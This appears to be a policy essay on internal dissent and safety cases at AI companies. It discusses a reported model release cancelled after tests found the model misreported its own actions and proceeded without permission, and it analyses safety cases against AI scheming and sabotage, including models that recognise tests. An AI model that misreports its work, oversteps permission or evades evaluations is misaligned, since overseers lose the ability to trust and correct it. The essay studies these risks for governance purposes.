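The best documented case of internal concerns changing a decision about a model came later that month. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company had dropped the plan because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, also reported for the Associated Press that researchers had raised the concerns, but described the decision as a delay.

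Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

This was clearly consequential, since OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away and explained why. But neither report mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the Raising Concerns Policy or any executive who wanted to go ahead. The researchers may have had to overcome opposition, or a manager may have agreed as soon as they presented the test results. Immediate agreement would reflect well on OpenAI's testing, but it would show little about what happens to an objector who is worried by test results that look fine to others.

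OpenAI could make the case much more informative by publishing the recommendation, the objections to it and the final decision. If the record showed that leaders first wanted to release the model and then changed their minds, the case would be among the strongest examples of effective dissent in any field.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On October 1, three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's request. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

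OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9 it added that they had violated clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

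The researchers gave their account in a letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's safety committee and another advisory council. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. The researchers also wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had kept his managers and board members informed.

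Wang, by contrast, had access to an executive's email for recruiting and, by her account, had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. The technical staff did not remove her access, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported within minutes. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to The Information, a news site.

Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. That is possible, but the public evidence does not establish it. OpenAI has not shown its findings to anyone outside the company, and the three may not know all of them. They also worked on different things, and an employer could reasonably object to an employee reading an executive's email even if it had welcomed every safety concern she raised.

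The two sides contradict each other on a point that would be fairly easy to check. OpenAI said its policies on sensitive information were clear, while Korbak and colleagues described working with METR before the rules had been settled. Publishing the rule that applied to METR that August, without the information it protected, would do much to show who was right. NASA's procedure of having both sides write down the facts they agree on would also have helped, because much of the argument since has been about what happened.

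OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. In 2024, it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI #8* that the leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete. This precedent makes suspicion understandable, but it too rests largely on the dismissed employee's account.

### Secrecy and unclear rules

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A description of how a model escaped its test environment could help attackers, and details of training methods could help competitors. OpenAI argued that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". An outside investigation of a security breach also requires employees to handle information carefully.

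In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because it is growing and because some information is both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely. Two hundred readers is still many more than the handful who see a State Department dissent message. But Anthropic relies on these employees to object if the public version hides too much, so it matters whether they include people willing to do that.

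The researchers' complaint is mostly compatible with all this. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, not to give up confidentiality. They argued that if employees can be dismissed today for conduct that was normal last month, everyone has to guess what is allowed. People who have to guess will tend to be very cautious. A safety researcher who isn't sure whether she may tell an evaluator about a worrying test result will probably say nothing, even though the company may have wanted the evaluator to know.

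Even if the three did break clear rules and OpenAI was justified in dismissing them, their colleagues, who have not seen the evidence, could still conclude that talking to METR is dangerous. There is little evidence that people actually fell silent. It comes mainly from the dismissed researchers, and nobody seems to have published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The company could run an anonymous survey asking employees whether they know what they may share with an outside evaluator and whether they have held back a concern since October.

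The researchers' fear that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR did not come true. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside organizations that would assess its systems from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees and publication, the subjects on which the researchers had asked for clarity. The letter may have had some influence, but Altman had promised independent evaluators this kind of access on September 12, before the dismissals.

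### The doubts reported in November

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

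OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Internal objections could also have influenced that delay, but Anthropic did not say whether they had.

The article is evidence that the October dismissals had not stopped people from talking, at least anonymously to a reporter. But it is a poor substitute for a formal record. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the safety staff or most of them, and a reader can't tell which models they meant, which tests worried them or how their managers answered. If each relevant expert had written down a verdict on a particular model, with reasons, the board would know all of this even if the public did not.

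The staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would make internal dissent more important, because outsiders could no longer test the models and might not know that a model existed. Anthropic's policy addresses part of this problem by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has already analyzed. But the company makes that determination itself, and an employee who disagrees still has no right to a written answer.

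## How dissent could be built into an AI safety case

AI companies' rules don't provide for a written answer to dissent. Such an answer could be tied to a safety case, which has to break the statement "this system is safe enough" into smaller statements and show what supports each one.

### Where an objection can attach

The researcher who doubts her company's sabotage tests might be reading a draft with the following structure. The main claim is that the new model is very unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Three smaller claims support it:

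1. The tests cover the important ways in which the model could do damage.
2. The model behaved well in the tests.
3. The model will behave in real work as it did in the tests.

The evidence for the three claims includes a list of sabotage methods, the test logs, and a comparison of test tasks with real ones. Inferences connect the evidence to these claims, and these claims to the main one.

Her objection is an undercutting defeater, which *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) defines as a flaw in an inference. She accepts the logs but doubts that they show how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. She could instead attack a claim directly with what engineers call a rebutting defeater, such as a record of the model disabling an alarm during real work. An undermining defeater would attack the evidence, for instance by showing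 that the logs omit crashed runs.

Reviewers can easily miss a flawed inference when every fact in the document is correct. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives examples about small drones, such as inferring that a drone will receive a radio signal in the air because it receives one on the ground, and treating 100 flights without trouble as proof of safety.

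A dissenter could also accept the whole argument but object to the acceptance threshold because she thinks the company is willing to run too much risk. No test can settle that dispute, so the people accountable for the risk have to answer her objection.

### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

On September 2, 2006, fuel escaped onto a hot pipe inside a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft flying over Afghanistan. The aircraft, which had an approved safety case, caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

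The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had compiled the case between 2001 and 2005, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reposted by Parallel Project Training, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports.

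The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the British regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, lists several false statements in the case. The case stated that the part of the aircraft where the fire began had equipment to detect and put out fires, but there was none. It stated that the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, when it was routinely used throughout the flight. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, although by 2006 operational Nimrods had "a leak per fortnight".

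The engineers at the Nimrods' base could probably have corrected all three statements. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) says nobody at the base had helped to write the case and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

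A right to dissent has to come with a copy of the draft, because the right would not have helped people who never saw the document. Recording a doubt was not enough either, since the fatal hazard was listed as unresolved about two years before the fire.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry write shorter safety cases itself, give front-line crews a major role, and rename the documents "risk cases" so that authors would stop assuming safety. In December 2009, he said the government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations.

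### Keeping a doubt open until someone resolves it

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) observes that safety engineers all question their own arguments, but often only implicitly. Eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University set out in a 2015 report, makes these doubts part of the written safety case. For each claim, inference and piece of evidence, engineers write down the reasons it could be wrong. They then look for evidence that rules out each reason, question that evidence in the same way, and stop when no reasonable doubts remain.

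*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes how Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count, such as nine doubts resolved out of ten. A count is risky because it gives every doubt the same weight. BAE had closed about six in ten of the Nimrod's hazards. If it had closed nine in ten, the count would have looked respectable even with the fire hazard still open.

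*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, calls for a systematic search for doubts, including counter-cases, which are full arguments that the system is not safe. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain how each doubt is resolved. Investigators may refute it, confirm it, in which case somebody has to change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt after assessing how likely and how serious the harm would be. Until they do one of these, the affected claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the conclusion that the system is safe.

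Under this rule, the Nimrod's open fire hazard would have been a reason to withhold approval. But the ministry's team could still have called the hazard tolerable, and so accepted it as a residual doubt. The reasons for accepting or dismissing a doubt therefore need to be recorded too. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each doubt, so that a reviewer can revisit a dismissal if an assumption stops being true.

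Barrett, Fox and colleagues want a safety case's authors to look for doubts first, followed by colleagues outside the team and then by outsiders. They mention an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defense system. They compare the process to a trial, in which the biases of the two sides largely cancel out. The comparison makes current AI practice look better than it is, because each side in a trial can normally see the evidence the other relies on, and outside reviewers of AI systems often can't.

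### What published AI safety cases do with disagreement

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both, and it listed some doubts about its own argument.

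*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this case. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately, then marked their objections as defeaters on the diagram of the argument and wrote three counter-cases. Their dissent was largely assigned, since they set out to show that the system was not safe.

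One of the reviewers' objections concerned DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and to a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither required stealth. CrowdStrike is a good example, but Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were also accidents, so they show that ordinary controls can fail but not how often those controls would catch a saboteur.

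The reviewers also thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. This is close to the hypothetical researcher's objection.

DeepMind's authors called their doubts important but expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. Publishing the doubts was more candid than anything BAE did with the Nimrod's hazards, but the doubts remained unresolved.

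The exchange lasted only one round. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on the reviewers' draft. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model. If it had not, no objection to it could have changed that decision. The reviewers' praise for Assurance 2.0 deserves less weight than their specific objections, because Bloomfield helped create the method.

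METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, one in 2025 and one in 2026. Anthropic's July 2026 policy goes further than DeepMind's practice in two useful ways. Outside reviewers must say whether any redaction in the public version hides something material to their disagreements. Each report must also discuss whether decisions since the last report to use certain models internally still look reasonable. But a full outside review can come too late to affect a decision, because reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes these reviews will be finished before the board's own.

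### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sabotage draft assigns 98 percent confidence to its first claim (the tests cover the important dangers), 97 percent to its second (the model behaved well), and 95 percent to its third (it will behave the same way in real work). The conclusion depends on all three claims, so if they are independent, confidence in it is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.90. This is above the 0.85 minimum that the company set in advance for going ahead. The remaining 0.10 is the chance that at least one claim is false, which is not the same as the chance of sabotage.

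A defeater can lower confidence in a claim by degrees, as in *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in safety cases. A colleague points out that the tests omit one way of tampering with training code, and the reviewers lower the first claim to 0.94. Confidence in the conclusion falls to 0.87, which is still enough for the case to pass. The researcher then shows that the model often recognized the tests. If the reviewers lower the third claim from 0.95 to 0.70 for that reason alone, confidence in the conclusion falls to 0.67 and the case fails.

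| Situation | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Conclusion, if the claims are independent | Conclusion, whatever the dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Colleague's objection | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.86–0.94 |
| Researcher's objection | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Three small objections | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.848 | 0.84–0.93 |
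| One cause that weakens two claims | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82–0.91 |

The fourth row shows a danger in answering objections one at a time. Each of the three small objections would leave confidence at about 0.88 on its own. A manager could therefore truthfully tell each objector that her point does not change the result, even though the three together bring confidence just below the threshold.

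The figures in the last column don't depend on the claims being independent. Confidence in the conclusion can't be higher than confidence in the weakest claim, or lower than one minus the sum of the doubts, which for the original draft is 1 − (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05), or 0.90. Barrett, Fox and colleagues list independence among the assumptions behind this lower limit, but the limit holds without it. The case therefore survives the colleague's objection but not the researcher's, however the claims are related.

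In the last row, whether the case passes depends on how the claims are related. Suppose there is weaker evidence that the model recognizes tests. This lowers confidence in the third claim to 0.91. It also lowers confidence in the second to 0.93, because a model that recognizes tests might also have hidden bad behavior from the logs. Multiplying the confidence in all three claims gives 0.83, which is below the bar. But if the second claim can be false only when the third is false too, multiplying all three counts the same doubt twice. The correct figure is then 0.98 × 0.91 = 0.89, and the case passes. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by estimating their confidence in each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplying those estimates.

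Real cases have many more parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that even a fragment with seven components needed 99.3 percent confidence in each to reach 95 percent overall. A more thorough argument can therefore end up with lower overall confidence just because it has more steps. The numbers are also subjective, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case chose not to publish any. The arithmetic is more useful for finding which objections matter most than for deciding whether to release a model. Under the Assurance 2.0 rule, the company would have to resolve even the colleague's objection before going ahead.

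### A procedure for objections

The procedure below is a new proposal assembled mostly from existing parts. None of the organizations described so far uses all of it. The last column of the table marks the new parts, and the deadlines that follow are also new.

| Step | Closest precedent | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Filing period before release | The NRC's five business days for a non-concurrence | Regular users of the model get the draft too |
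| Named respondent | The NRC's rule that the signer's manager decides | The respondent comes from outside the team that built the model |
| Written reply | The NRC's written evaluation | The reply must state one of three outcomes and a level of confidence |
| Right to go to the board | NASA's appeals up to the administrator | Release waits for the ruling, up to a fixed limit |
| Publication with redactions | BEIR III's printed dissents and Anthropic's disclosure of redactions | Objection and reply appear together |
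| Date or event that reopens the question | The limits on validity sketched by Buhl and colleagues | Approval lapses unless someone renews it |
| Later scoring | The NRC's 2002 review of old cases | Both sides make predictions in advance |

**Filing period.** The company would send the draft to everyone who tested the model, monitors it or uses it heavily at work, and give them five business days to file objections. Each expert would record a private verdict on every claim before discussing the draft, as the FDA's advisers vote before hearing one another's votes. An objector would identify the claim, evidence, inference or threshold she disputes, give reasons, and say what result would change her mind. Five days is short for people with other work, and a manager could change the draft on the fourth day, so the period should restart for any passage that changes. If the company plans to use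 the model internally first, the period has to end before that use begins, because sabotage could happen during internal use.

A named respondent would answer a dissent within five business days. This person would understand the tests, have had no part in building the model, and have the power to change the safety case. Finding such a person is difficult, because in a small field most qualified people may have worked on the model. A company could borrow a respondent from an outside evaluator that already has access to its systems.

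The respondent would have to reply in writing and either refute the doubt, change the case or the system, or accept the remaining risk and name the person who accepts it. Both sides would state their confidence in the disputed claim. Respondents may use stock phrases, so a colleague who does not know the outcome should check whether the reply addresses the objector's reasons.

An objector who found the reply inadequate would have two business days to appeal to a board committee, which would have three to rule. The board could still approve the release, but one named person would have to sign the reasons for overruling the objector, as Michael Griffin effectively did for the shuttle. Directors will usually know less about the tests than either side, so a joint memorandum of agreed facts like NASA's would help them. Objections to the threshold would go straight to the board, because deciding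 how much risk to accept is its job.

The company would publish the objection and the reply together within 30 days of release, leaving out the objector's name if she wished. It would mark each redaction and give a reason. Its lawyers will probably dislike this, because a published warning would help anyone who sued after an accident, and managers might respond by discouraging people from filing objections. A law that limited the use of such records in court would reduce that pressure, but would also make it harder for victims to prove what the company knew.

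Each accepted doubt would have an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away, and would be reopened sooner if a specified event occurred, such as a new test that the model is less likely to recognize. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with a model, after which the developer needs a new case. Withdrawing a model that customers rely on costs much more than delaying one, so a review after release could easily become a formality. If approval lapsed by default, somebody would at least have to sign a renewal.

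Each side would make a prediction that a later test can check, and the company would score it. Suppose the researcher gives a 40 percent chance that a better-disguised test will catch the model in sabotage within 90 days, and the respondent gives 5 percent. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0, so lower scores are better. If the test catches the model, the researcher scores 0.36 and the respondent 0.90. If it doesn't, they score 0.16 and 0.0025. As with the shuttle's safe landing, one result is weak evidence of who judged the risk better, but average scores over several dozen objections would be stronger evidence. Some people would be afraid to file objections if they knew they would be scored, so the company should publish averages only for objectors and respondents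 as groups, and keep individual scores out of appraisals.

### Secrecy, speed and strategic objections

The reviewers of DeepMind's case had no detailed description of the system or its oversight, and no hazard analysis. They recommend that a developer with secret evidence disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The same rule should apply inside a company. A researcher without clearance can challenge an inference, but she can't find a fault in logs she isn't allowed to read. Someone from outside the project team should therefore have full access to all the secret evidence and be required to look for faults in it.

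The filing, reply and appeal steps take 15 business days if all are used, the maximum the NRC now allows for a single non-concurrence. One round of review of DeepMind's case took about four person-months. A company could reduce the delay by having outsiders examine the structure of the argument while the model is still in training, leaving only the new test results to review in the last few weeks.

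Managers will also want to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett, Fox and colleagues start with doubts about the logic of the argument. For each of the rest, they add the chance that the doubt is correct to the gain in confidence if it turns out to be wrong, then divide by the effort needed to investigate it. In their example, one doubt scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38, and comes before one that scores 0.85. The gains in the example are so small that the formula mostly favors doubts that are likely to be correct and easy to check. A hazard like the Nimrod's, which took real work to assess, might have had to wait. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights, but the severity of the hazard should count separately.

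Some people will object for tactical reasons. An employee who opposes every release could object to every draft, and a team could object to delay another team that competes with it for computing power. The time limits restrict what either can gain, and the company can answer duplicate objections together. The company should not judge motives, because a person with a bad motive may still have found a real fault. The NRC also tells its panels to ignore motives.

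Developers can also mislead readers by logging weak doubts that they know they can refute. *Defeater Cards* warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A published log should therefore show who raised each doubt. If the developers raised nearly all of them and refuted every one, readers should be suspicious.

### AI systems as objectors

An AI system could read every draft overnight and list possible faults. *CoDefeater* (2024) examined how well language models find defeaters in two case studies, and today's models are far stronger. The main difficulty is volume. If a model produces 300 plausible doubts and each one must get a written reply, the respondents will have no time to answer the researcher.

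A sensible rule, also a new proposal, would be to log every AI-generated doubt but require a written reply only when an employee adopts it under her own name. Adopting it shows her colleagues that someone with relevant knowledge believes it, and the experiments on devil's advocates suggest they will then take it more seriously. The company should still run any test that takes little time or money, even if nobody adopts the doubt.

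AI systems' estimates of how serious a doubt is deserve more caution. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, how likely each of eight doubts about a safety case on hacking was to be valid. The method had done well on a selected set of forecasting questions. For seven of the doubts, the average answers fell between 62 and 73 percent and changed little when the researchers repeated the exercise. That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because copies of one model tend to share the same errors. The eighth doubt, that a model might scheme to get around its training, averaged only 19 percent. People have the most reason to want evidence other than an AI's opinion when the question is whether a model might scheme.

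A company should not rely on a model to review the safety case for that model's own release, because a model that intended sabotage would have a reason to leave out important doubts. A model from another developer would be a better choice, although models trained on similar data may share blind spots. If the model under review objects to its own release, the company should investigate the objection as it would a surprising test result.
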